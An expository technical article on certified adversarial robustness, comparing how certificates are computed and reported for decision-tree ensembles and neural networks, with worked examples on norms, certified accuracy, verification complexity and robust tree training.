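# Certified robustness of decision trees compared with neural networks

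## What a robustness certificate says, and what must be fixed before two are compared

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated size alters a classifier's answer. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling a handwritten digit or predicting whether a loan applicant will repay or default. Decision trees, usually many of them added together, are a common choice for tables of records, while neural networks dominate for images. Researchers can produce certificates for both kinds of model, and papers on both report the result as a percentage of test inputs. These percentages are often not comparable, because each depends on choices about what to measure and how.

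### Small changes that flip an answer

Certificates are a response to a weakness that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) demonstrated in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using a photograph from ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 classes. They calculated whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the error of a network called GoogLeNet, then moved every value by .007 in the harmful direction. This step matched the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. No viewer could see the change, yet GoogLeNet gave a different answer. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example.

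Tabular data has the same problem. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) describe a bank customer who enters false information because they expect a model to reject their loan application. A bank employee may check the stated income, so the customer does better to alter a field that the model uses but the employee ignores (their example is the number of pets). In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans, altering only fields that an applicant could plausibly manipulate. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a neural network's mean number of predicted defaults from 17,688 to 16,617.

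### From input to class

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold ("is the income at least 40,000?") until it reaches a leaf, which holds a class or a score. A tree with a single comparison is a decision stump. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, write a stump as a function that returns w_l when the feature is below the threshold and w_l + w_r otherwise. A boosted ensemble adds up the scores of T stumps or trees, F(x) = f₁(x) + … + f_T(x), each trained to improve on the sum of the earlier ones. With two classes, the sign of F(x) gives the predicted class. A random forest, the other common tree ensemble, predicts by a vote among its trees.

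Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. Every layer except the last then replaces negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

### Norms, radii and accuracies

A norm turns a change to many features into one number. If a change raises one feature by 0.03, lowers a second by 0.04 and leaves a third alone, its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single feature, is 0.04. Its ℓ2 norm, the straight-line length, is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of the changes, is 0.07. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change, measured in the chosen norm, that the guarantee must cover.

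A classifier f is robust at an input x for radius ε if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. For most models, the exact distance at which the prediction first changes is hard to compute, so certification methods usually prove a smaller radius. The largest radius a method can prove for a prediction is that prediction's certified radius, which *MACER* (2020), a paper on training networks for large certified radii, treats as a lower bound on the true one. For a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x + b, however, the ℓ2 distance from x to the decision boundary is exactly |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂.

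Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier gets right. Certified accuracy at ε is the share that it gets right with a certified radius of at least ε. Correctness has to be checked separately because a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a model that is confidently wrong about an input can be proven to stay wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

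Ten invented test points show how the two accuracies fit together.

| Test point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Certified radius | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The curve plots certified accuracy against ε. At ε = 0 every prediction is stable, so the curve starts at the clean accuracy, here 80%. It drops by ten percentage points each time ε passes the radius of a correctly classified point. It is 70% at ε = 0.02, 60% at 0.05, 30% at 0.10 and 10% at 0.20, and it reaches zero just past 0.22. Point 10 has the largest radius but never counts towards certified accuracy because it is misclassified.

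Suppose a second classifier gets six of the ten right, each with a certified radius of 0.11. Its curve is flat at 60% up to 0.11 and zero afterwards. The first classifier is ahead at ε = 0.02, level at 0.05, far behind at 0.10 and ahead again at 0.20. A paper that reports a single ε could therefore show any of these rankings, depending on the ε chosen.

Certified accuracy falls with radius in much the same way for real classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes an ImageNet classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. One version had 57% clean accuracy and a certified accuracy of 37% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 and 19% at 2.0.

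### Limits from above and below

The goal is to measure true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose prediction no perturbation within ε can change. An attack gives only an upper bound on it, the empirical robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and still gets right under the attack. A successful attack proves that the input is not robust, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

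The limit can be very loose. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and gave one of the networks an unusually heavy penalty on large weights. Against an attack of five gradient steps, the penalised network had an accuracy of 7.11% and the other 0.12%. With 100 steps, the penalised network fell below 0.1% as well, so its apparent advantage came from the shortness of the first attack.

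A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input whose predicted class some allowed perturbation can change. A sound verifier may fail to certify an input that is in fact robust, so its certified accuracy is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, also determines whether each input is robust, so its certified accuracy then equals the true robust accuracy. Tree verifiers work out which leaves a perturbed input can reach, while network verifiers bound the class scores or solve for them.

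Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, closed the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test samples and a certificate for all the others, so the robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%. They also note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, because it leaves some inputs undecided and therefore a gap between the two accuracies.

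A certificate may be unsound for two reasons. Certificates from random noise are statistical, and Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance that a given radius was wrong. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the radius that a theorem gives in exact arithmetic from the one that a program computes with rounded numbers, which may be unsound.

### Converting published tables

Some papers report errors, while others report accuracies. Robust test error is the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong or would get wrong under some perturbation within ε. Robust accuracy is 100% minus robust error, so an upper bound on robust error gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and vice versa. Andriushchenko and Hein list both bounds for their boosted trees and for a convolutional network by Xiao and colleagues, on MNIST with ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm. All figures below are percentages.

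| Model | Test error | Lower bound, robust error | Upper bound, robust error | Clean accuracy | Upper limit, robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.67 | 7.95 | 19.32 | 97.33 | 92.05 | 80.68 |
| Boosted trees | 2.68 | 12.46 | 12.46 | 97.32 | 87.54 | 87.54 |

For the trees, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so the true robust accuracy is 87.54%. For the network, it is somewhere between 80.68% and 92.05%. Comparing the upper bounds puts the network ahead by about 4.5 percentage points, while comparing the certified accuracies, which are the lower bounds, puts the trees ahead by almost 7. These figures don't settle which model is more robust, but they do show that more examples are certified for the trees than for the network.

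Papers define the same terms differently. "Adversarial accuracy" means the exact robust accuracy in Tjeng and colleagues and the share of inputs that survive an attack in Lee and Chandrakasan. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) defines it as the fraction of samples on which the prediction stays the same. That definition doesn't mention the true label, so stable mistakes would count in the model's favour. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the lower bound that a verifier gives, the reverse of the sense above. It is therefore safer to check how the figures in a column were computed than to rely on its heading.

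### What has to match

Two certified accuracies are comparable only if they were computed with the same norm, radius, feature scaling, number of classes, test subset, verifier and time limit.

A certificate in one norm can give a much weaker guarantee in another. According to Cohen and colleagues, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers changing one pixel by its full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 does not cover the first change, but it covers changing every pixel in the image by up to 8 levels. With d features, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.009, a little over 2/255.

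Readers can easily forget to check whether two results use the same radius, though the check is simple. Tjeng and colleagues' network reaches 95.62% and the boosted trees reach 87.54%, both on MNIST under the ℓ∞ norm, but the radius for the trees is three times as large.

Scaling causes a bigger problem, because it changes what ε means without changing its value. Suppose a stump approves loan applicants whose credit score, on a scale from 0 to 100, is at least 40, and an applicant scores 43. With ε = 0.05, the certificate covers scores from 42.95 to 43.05, and a verifier will certify the approval. If all scores are divided by 100, the threshold becomes 0.40 and the applicant's score becomes 0.43, so the stump treats every applicant exactly as before. But ε = 0.05 now covers 0.38 to 0.48, or 38 to 48 points on the old scale. The verifier can no longer certify the approval, because the stump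 rejects an applicant with 38 points. Covering the original range on the new scale requires ε = 0.0005.

Features are often scaled by their smallest and largest values in the data, which makes the meaning of ε depend on outliers. The highest annual income in the raw data of Niewzwaag and colleagues is 8,706,582, and the median is 64,000. If that maximum had set the scale, their ε of 0.1 would have allowed an applicant to misstate income by about 870,000. They sensibly removed implausible values before scaling, but the size of a 0.1 change then depends on the cut-off. Scaling also affects ε for images. Goodfellow and colleagues' ε of .007 was one step of an 8-bit image in GoogLeNet's own input units, whereas on pixels scaled to [0, 1] one step is 1/255, about .004.

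The number of classes affects how hard the task is. At ε = 0.3, Andriushchenko and Hein certify 95.9% of test images when their boosted trees only distinguish 2s from 6s, and 87.54% when the trees classify all ten digits. They allowed much deeper trees for the ten-digit task.

Certification is slow, so researchers often certify only a sample of the test set. Cohen and colleagues used all of the CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images. At an accuracy near 50%, a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way, which is larger than many published improvements. Sampling can also change the mix of classes. Gerlach and colleagues cut their larger tables to 10,000 records and, where possible, made the classes more even in size.

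The same model can score very differently under two verifiers. For ordinary boosted trees on the task of telling 2 from 6, Andriushchenko and Hein report a robust accuracy of 10.4% with an exact method adapted from Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, while their own fast bound certifies none of the inputs. Time limits can also lower the score, because an input that runs out of time counts as uncertified even if the model is robust there. Tjeng and colleagues stopped after 1,200 seconds on an input. Gerlach and colleagues allowed 48 hours to train, tune and verify each method on each data set, and left methods that could not finish out of the results for the larger tables.

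A comparison that passes all these checks may still use only one hand-picked setting per method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that this is misleading, because training settings trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. They instead compare each method's Pareto front, the set of models for which neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other.

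### The classifier that always gives the same answer

A classifier that always returns the same class is perfectly robust because no perturbation can change its answer. Its certified radius is unlimited, and its certified accuracy at every ε equals the share of test inputs that belong to that class. If that class is the most common one, this share is the majority-class rate.

In the loan data, borrowers repaid about 80% of the loans, so a program that always predicts "repaid" has a clean accuracy of about 80% and a certified accuracy of about 80% at any radius, even though it approves every loan that will default. The three models that Niewzwaag and colleagues trained reached clean accuracies of 82.2% to 82.6%. In a preliminary test in which the attacker could alter every feature, accuracy at ε = 0.1 fell to 76%. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on certified accuracy, so no sound verifier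 could certify more than 76% for the attacked model, which is less than the roughly 80% for the program that always predicts "repaid".

Averages hide the problem further. Some papers on randomized smoothing summarise the whole curve by the average certified radius, in which wrong answers count as zero (for the ten invented points it is 0.075). Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a constant classifier can make this average arbitrarily high, given enough noisy samples per input. In their example two classes are equally common, so the constant classifier gets half of the inputs right. A competing classifier is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input, and so gets every input right. The constant classifier still has the higher average with 50 copies per input, 0.565 to 0.544. Its average is lower with 100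 copies, 0.750 to 0.756, and higher again with 200, 0.913 to 0.909.

Certified accuracy should therefore be reported with clean accuracy and the majority-class rate. A certified accuracy of 80% with a clean accuracy of 95% is a real achievement if the largest class holds half the records. It is no achievement if that class holds 80% of them, because a constant classifier that always predicts the largest class would also reach 80%. This baseline is the first number to check when one class dominates a table, but it rarely affects conclusions on MNIST, where the ten digits are about equally common and the constant classifier scores near 10%.

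## Certifying a decision tree and an ensemble of trees

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes, one per leaf, and gives every input in a box the same answer. To certify a prediction, one measures the distance from the input to the nearest box with a different answer, which is fast. An ensemble adds the scores of many trees whose boxes overlap, and the number of combinations of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Exact methods have to account for every combination that a perturbed input can reach, and sometimes take hours. Faster methods ignore some conflicts between trees, so they certify fewer inputs.

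### One tree

In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) build the boxes from the root down. The root's box is the whole input space, and each split cuts a box in two along one feature. If a node tests whether income is at most 40,000, one child's box keeps the incomes up to 40,000 and the other keeps the higher ones, while the ranges of all other features stay the same. Each leaf's box therefore has one interval per feature.

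The smallest change that moves an input into a given box leaves each feature that already lies in its interval unchanged and moves every other feature to the nearer end of its interval. The norm of this change is the distance to the box. The exact certified radius is the smallest distance to any box with a different label.

Take a tree that first checks whether x₁ ≤ 0.5. If so, it rejects when x₂ ≤ 0.3. If not, it rejects when x₂ ≤ 0.25. It approves everything else, including the input (0.6, 0.4). Two leaves reject, at these distances from the input:

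| Rejecting leaf | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The radius for each norm is the smallest number in its distance column, which is 0.10 for ℓ∞, 0.14 for ℓ2 and 0.15 for ℓ1. A change of exactly that size can reach the rejecting leaf, so the certificate covers all smaller changes. The nearest rejecting leaf depends on the norm, because the ℓ1 norm adds the two changes together when both features have to move.

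With n nodes and d features, storing a full box at every node takes time proportional to nd. Chen and colleagues reduced this to n for the ℓ∞ norm by keeping a single box in memory and updating only the interval that the current split changes. In *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that the box distance also gives the exact answer in the other norms. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) reduced the time for those norms to n.

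### Boosted stumps under the ℓ∞ norm

A stump looks at only one feature, so an ensemble of stumps is a sum of one-feature functions. Andriushchenko and Hein use this to compute the worst score exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1, so that yF(x) is positive when the prediction is right. The prediction is robust if yF(x + δ) stays positive for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Grouping the stumps by the feature they split on gives

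min yF(x + δ) = G₁ + G₂ + … + G_d,

where G_k is the lowest total that the stumps on feature k can reach when that feature moves by at most ε. The two sides are equal because the ℓ∞ norm lets each feature move by up to ε whatever the others do. One perturbation can therefore bring every feature to its worst value at once.

The total score of the stumps on feature k changes only at their thresholds, so finding G_k only requires sorting the thresholds, stepping through those between x_k − ε and x_k + ε with a running total, and keeping the lowest value. Sorting the thresholds across all features takes O(T log T) time, where T is the total number of stumps.

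Here is an example with the input (0.6, 0.4), label +1 and ε = 0.1. Stump A gives +1 if x₁ ≥ 0.55 and −1 otherwise. Stump B gives +0.8 if x₂ ≥ 0.2 and −0.8 otherwise. Stump C gives −0.5 if x₁ ≥ 0.65 and +0.5 otherwise. The clean score is 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3. An attacker can move x₁ anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, which covers three ranges:

| x₁ | Stump A | Stump C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0.50 to just below 0.55 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
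| from 0.55 to just below 0.65 | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| from 0.65 to 0.70 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The worst total for x₁ is −0.5. The other feature, x₂, stays between 0.3 and 0.5, so stump B always gives +0.8. The exact worst score is −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3, which is positive, so the method certifies the input.

A cruder calculation adds the worst case of each stump separately, which gives −1 from A, +0.8 from B and −0.5 from C, or −0.7 in total. This fails to certify the input, even though no perturbation within ε can flip it. Stump A gives −1 only when x₁ is below 0.55, and stump C gives −0.5 only when x₁ is at least 0.65, so the two can't happen together. The cruder calculation therefore certifies a much smaller radius. Its sum turns negative once ε passes 0.05, whereas the exact worst-case score stays at +0.3 until ε passes 0.2, where x₂ can drop below stump B's threshold.

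On real data the loss was much smaller. Andriushchenko and Hein compared the two calculations on eight two-class tasks, and for ordinary boosted stumps the cruder one never lowered certified accuracy by more than about two percentage points. On the cod-rna dataset, for example, it certified 55.1% of the records, and the exact one certified 57.2%. Still, the exact calculation only requires a sort, so there is little reason to use the cruder one for stumps.

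### Why deeper trees are harder

The score of a tree with two or more levels depends on several features jointly, so an ensemble of such trees no longer splits into one sum per feature. Sending the input to a bad leaf in one tree restricts the values of several features, and each restriction can prevent the input from reaching bad leaves in other trees.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that the exact problem is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve many other problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof starts from one of these, 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, such as "a or not b or c". They turn each clause into a tree, with x_i > 0.5 standing for "variable i is true". With m clauses,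 the one path on which the clause is false ends in a leaf with score −m, and all other leaves score +1. An assignment that satisfies every clause gives a total of m. If any clause is false, the total is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

Chen and colleagues give a more detailed limit. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, exact verification takes at most on the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d steps, whichever is smaller. This is polynomial if either the number of trees or the number of features is fixed, but the limit is useful only if one of them is very small. One of their models, for a diabetes table with 8 features, has 20 trees with up to 32 leaves each, which makes the smaller expression about 7 × 10²⁴. An exact solver still needed less than a tenth of a second per record, so the worst-case limit is a poor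 guide to how long verifying a particular ensemble will take.

### From a cheap sum to an exact answer

The fastest method for deeper trees repeats the cruder calculation from the stump example. For each tree, Andriushchenko and Hein find the worst score among all leaves whose boxes a perturbed input can reach, then add up these scores. This takes time proportional to the total number of leaves. The true worst score can't be lower than this sum, because no single perturbation can lower the total more than the worst perturbation for each tree separately. A positive sum therefore proves robustness, but a negative sum doesn't rule it out.

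How far the sum falls short of the exact figure depends heavily on the ensemble. For ordinary boosted trees, it certified 38.3% of the diabetes records at ε = 0.05, against an exact figure of 44.8%, and 52.9% of the cod-rna records at ε = 0.025, against 62.4%. When Andriushchenko and Hein trained the trees to do well on this sum, the gap shrank to at most half a percentage point on all eight tasks.

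Kantchelian and colleagues avoid the loss altogether with a mixed-integer program, which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints and restricts some variables to whole numbers. A variable equal to 0 or 1 records the outcome of each comparison in the ensemble, and further variables mark the leaf that the input reaches in each tree. Constraints ensure that each tree has exactly one active leaf, that this leaf agrees with the comparisons on its path, and that comparisons on the same feature agree with one another. In the three-stump example, let p be 1 if x₁ < 0.55 and q be 1 if x₁ < 0.65, and let each be 0 otherwise. Any number below 0.55 is also below 0.65, so the program includes the constraint p ≤ q. This excludes p = 1 and q = 0, the impossible combination that spoiled the stump-by-stump sum. Another constraint requires the total score to have the wrong sign, and the solver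 looks for the smallest perturbation that satisfies all the constraints.

Solving the program gives the exact certified radius in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, or in the ℓ0 "norm", which counts how many features change. The program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble's, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 23 seconds per image for 1,000 shallow trees that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, and 367 seconds for 200 deeper trees that distinguish all ten digits. Allowing fractions in place of whole numbers gives a valid but loose lower bound on the radius. For the 2s and 6s, this bound averaged 0.016, compared with a true average radius of 0.057, and took half as long to compute as the exact radius.

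Kantchelian and colleagues used their program to compare ordinary models on 100 images of 2s and 6s. Boosted trees and random forests were easier to fool than linear models and a small neural network in every norm they tried. They computed the smallest perturbation that fooled the trees exactly, but used an attack to estimate it for the network. A better attack might have found smaller perturbations, so the comparison could overstate the network's advantage.

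Chen and colleagues' own method lies between the quick sum and the exact program. They draw a graph with a point for every leaf that a perturbed input can reach, and join two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. A set of leaves, one from each tree and all joined to one another, is called a clique. For every clique, some input reaches all of its leaves, because boxes have a region in common whenever every pair of them overlaps. On any single feature, each box covers an interval. The interval that starts last overlaps each of the others, so none of them has ended when it starts. The same holds for every feature separately. The exact worst score is therefore the worst total over all cliques.

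Listing every clique is too slow for large ensembles, so Chen and colleagues merge the trees in small groups. Within each group of, for example, four trees, they find every combination of leaves whose boxes overlap and treat it as one leaf of a larger tree, with the common region as its box and the summed score as its value. They then add up the worst values from each group. This rules out conflicts within a group but ignores those between groups. Without any merging, the method is the tree-by-tree sum. Merging the groups again gives a tighter bound, and merging everything into one group gives the exact answer.

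One round of merging can be enough. For the 2s and 6s, merging in groups of four proved an average radius of 0.046, or 81% of the exact value, in 0.6 seconds per image instead of 23. Also accounting for overlaps between neighbouring groups raised this to 0.050 but took 2.4 seconds. Over nine data sets, merging gave an average radius between 66% and 100% of the exact value for ordinary boosted trees. Some of these percentages are rough, because the exact program was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on 50 inputs instead of 500. Further merging soon becomes impractical because, according to *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), the difficulty of each step grows exponentially and the algorithm stalls after a few steps.

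With more than two classes, the merging method compares the correct class with each other class in turn and keeps the smallest radius, so ten digit classes require nine runs per image. The method also accepts any box of perturbations, so ε can differ between features. For loan applicants, one could allow a large change in stated income, a small one in age and none in a field that the bank checks.

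Other tools use abstraction or logic. Abstraction tools analyze whole regions of inputs at once. Ranzato and Zanella's SILVA represents these regions as boxes, which according to Calzavara and colleagues makes it exact for the ℓ∞ norm but may make it too pessimistic for other norms. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers check whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Here the conditions describe the trees, the allowed perturbations and a wrong answer. If the conditions contradict each other, the input is robust. Otherwise, the solution is an adversarial example. Both approaches still take exponential time in the worst case. Calzavara and colleagues ran SILVA on a random forest of 101 trees with about 4,200 test images of 2s and 6s. It left 434 images undecided with a limit of one second per image, 190 with a limit of one minute and 166 with a limit of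 ten minutes.

### Which norms are easy

The choice of norm makes no difference to how hard the problem is for a single tree or for an ensemble of deeper trees, but it matters a great deal for stumps. Wang and colleagues worked out the missing cases:

| Norm | One tree | Boosted stumps | Ensemble of deeper trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | linear time | O(T log T) | NP-complete |
| ℓ0 | linear time | O(T + d log d) | NP-complete |
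| ℓ1 and ℓ2 | linear time | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Under the ℓ0 norm, an attacker may change a fixed number of features by any amount. The verifier computes the most harm that changing each feature can do, sorts these values, and adds up the largest ones.

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are harder because changes to all features share one budget. Suppose three stumps on different features have thresholds at distances of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.07 from the input, and crossing them lowers the score by 4, 5 and 8. The clean score is 8.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 can cross all three thresholds, but with an ℓ1 radius of 0.1, the distances crossed can total at most 0.1. Crossing the threshold at 0.07 lowers the score most per unit of distance, but it lowers it by only 8 and leaves too little budget to cross another. Crossing the other two uses 0.09 and lowers the score by 9, which flips the prediction.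 This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items under a weight limit, and Wang and colleagues used it to prove that exact verification under these norms is NP-complete.

They also give a faster method, sound but not complete, that divides the budget into small steps and rounds in the attacker's favour. Later papers sometimes overlook the differences between norms. Calzavara and colleagues, for instance, describe the problem as NP-complete for stumps under arbitrary norms, which isn't true of ℓ∞ or ℓ0.

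For deeper trees, the shortcut behind the merging method also fails when the norm changes, because it relies on the set of inputs within the radius being a box. That is true for ℓ∞ but not for ℓ1 or ℓ2. Suppose one leaf requires x₁ to rise by 0.08 and another requires x₂ to rise by 0.08. Their boxes overlap, and each is within an ℓ1 radius of 0.1, but the overlap is at an ℓ1 distance of 0.16. Wang and colleagues therefore check the distance to the overlap each time they merge boxes, which makes the method sound and useful for any norm.

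### Ensembles built to be verified

Calzavara and colleagues restrict the ensemble to make verification easy, instead of looking for a faster verifier. In their large-spread ensembles, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. A perturbation can move a feature only within a window of width 2ε, so the feature can never cross thresholds in two different trees. Stumps A and C from the earlier example have thresholds 0.10 apart, which is not enough for ε = 0.1 but would be for any ε below 0.05.

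If the trees in an ensemble use different features, attacks on them can't interfere with each other. Suppose an odd number m of such trees decide by majority vote. For each tree, the verifier finds the smallest perturbation that changes its vote to the wrong class. It sorts these perturbations by size, combines the smallest (m + 1)/2, and checks whether the result fits within ε. This takes O(N + m log m) time for N nodes in total and is exact in every norm.

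Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees from their ordinary forests broke the condition, because the trees used the same important features with the same thresholds. The researchers therefore train more trees than they need, pick the ones that conflict least, and move the remaining thresholds apart. They can also divide the features among groups of trees, which prevents conflicts between groups.

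How much this reduces accuracy depends on the data. The table shows forests of 101 trees at the largest ε tested for each data set. The Fashion-MNIST task is to distinguish T-shirts from dresses in small images, and REWEMA is a tabular data set for detecting malware. The table gives a range where SILVA left some inputs undecided for the ordinary forest.

| Data set | ε (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Certified accuracy, large-spread |
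|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On the images, the large-spread forests gain far more in robustness than they lose in clean accuracy. The trade-off is worse on the two tabular datasets. On Webspam, a collection of spam and ordinary web pages, the restriction lowers clean accuracy by nine points and raises certified accuracy by one. Calzavara and colleagues attribute the loss on REWEMA to a few numerical features that the ordinary forest uses heavily and the large-spread forest uses less.

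The verifier CARVE checked all the MNIST test images in 129 seconds with 0.03 GB of memory. SILVA took 14,448 seconds and up to 64 GB on an ordinary forest, and left 190 images undecided. CARVE can't verify ordinary forests, so it ran on a different kind. The figures therefore show the combined benefit of changing the model and the verifier, not the benefit of a better verifier alone.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to boosted trees, which add up scores instead of counting votes. During training, each new tree is forbidden to use a threshold too close to one in an earlier tree. Under the ℓ∞ norm, adding up the worst case of each tree then gives the exact worst case for the ensemble, because the worst cases of different trees can always occur together. Verification takes time proportional to the number of nodes. Under the ℓ0,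 ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, it is NP-hard even for these restricted ensembles. With majority voting, every vote counts the same, so the attacker changes the votes that need the smallest perturbations. With boosting, some trees need only a small perturbation but change the score only a little, so the attacker faces a knapsack problem again. Calzavara and colleagues solve it with a table of partial results, which is fast as long as the perturbation budget divides into a modest number of steps.

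Boosting also removed most of the loss in accuracy. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the large-spread ensembles matched ordinary ones to the nearest percentage point on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Webspam, and under the ℓ0 and ℓ1 norms they lost at most three points. To compare speed on 500 inputs, Calzavara and colleagues trained ordinary ensembles of the same size. Their verifier took 4 seconds on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.015, while SILVA took 3,448. But SILVA was faster on MNIST at ε = 0.01, taking 1 second compared with 13 for the new verifier.

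These results are all for two-class tasks and small radii, and the method is likely to be much more restrictive at large radii. At ε = 0.3, the radius that Andriushchenko and Hein used for MNIST, different trees' thresholds on the same pixel would have to be more than 0.6 apart. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so at most two trees could use any given pixel.

### When verification fails

An exact method fails visibly, by running out of time or memory, and the inputs it leaves undecided create a gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. Using SILVA with a limit of ten seconds per input, Calzavara and colleagues could only place the robust accuracy of ordinary boosted trees on Webspam between 61% and 97% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0008. Under the ℓ0 norm, the mixed-integer program timed out on more than 90% of the Webspam inputs.

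Training for robustness can make the exact search slower. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees by adding adversarial examples to its training data, and the solver still hadn't found the exact answer after a day. So they limited the search to an hour and reported the smallest successful perturbation found by then. The size of that perturbation is an upper limit on the certified radius, so it can't serve as a certificate.

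A bound that is fast to compute always returns a result, so its failures are easier to miss. A low certified accuracy may mean that the model is fragile or that the bound is loose, and attacks on trees can be too weak to show which. For the ordinary ensemble on 2s and 6s, the attack that Chen and colleagues tested needed an average perturbation of 0.152 to change the answer, nearly three times the true minimum of 0.057. Running an exact solver on a small random sample of the inputs is more informative. If even that is too slow, one can add another round of merging and check whether the bound rises noticeably, which would show that it was loose.

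## Training trees so that more of their predictions can be certified

Ordinary training ignores how close a split lies to the data, so a tree can classify every training point correctly and still change its prediction after a tiny perturbation. Robust training scores each split by how well it separates the classes after an attacker has moved the data in the worst possible way. The main methods differ in how precisely they calculate this worst case, and in whether they consider one split, a whole tree or an ensemble. For boosted trees, training on a proven bound on the worst case has worked better than training on examples from an attack.

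### Why ordinary splits are fragile

Suppose six past borrowers have credit scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.48, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first three defaulted and the last three repaid. A standard tree algorithm tries a threshold between each pair of neighbouring scores and measures the Gini impurity of the two resulting groups, 1 − p² − q², where p and q are the shares of the two classes in a group. The impurity is 0 if a group contains only one class and 0.5 if it is an even mix. The algorithm picks the threshold that gives the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size. Here it picks 0.50, which separates the classes perfectly.

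With ε = 0.1, however, the borrowers at 0.48 and 0.52 can both cross this threshold. If they swap sides, each group contains two borrowers of one class and one of the other, and the score rises to 0.44. At a threshold of 0.34, no borrower can cross, because the nearest ones are 0.14 away. This split misclassifies the borrower at 0.48, but no perturbation within ε can make the split worse.

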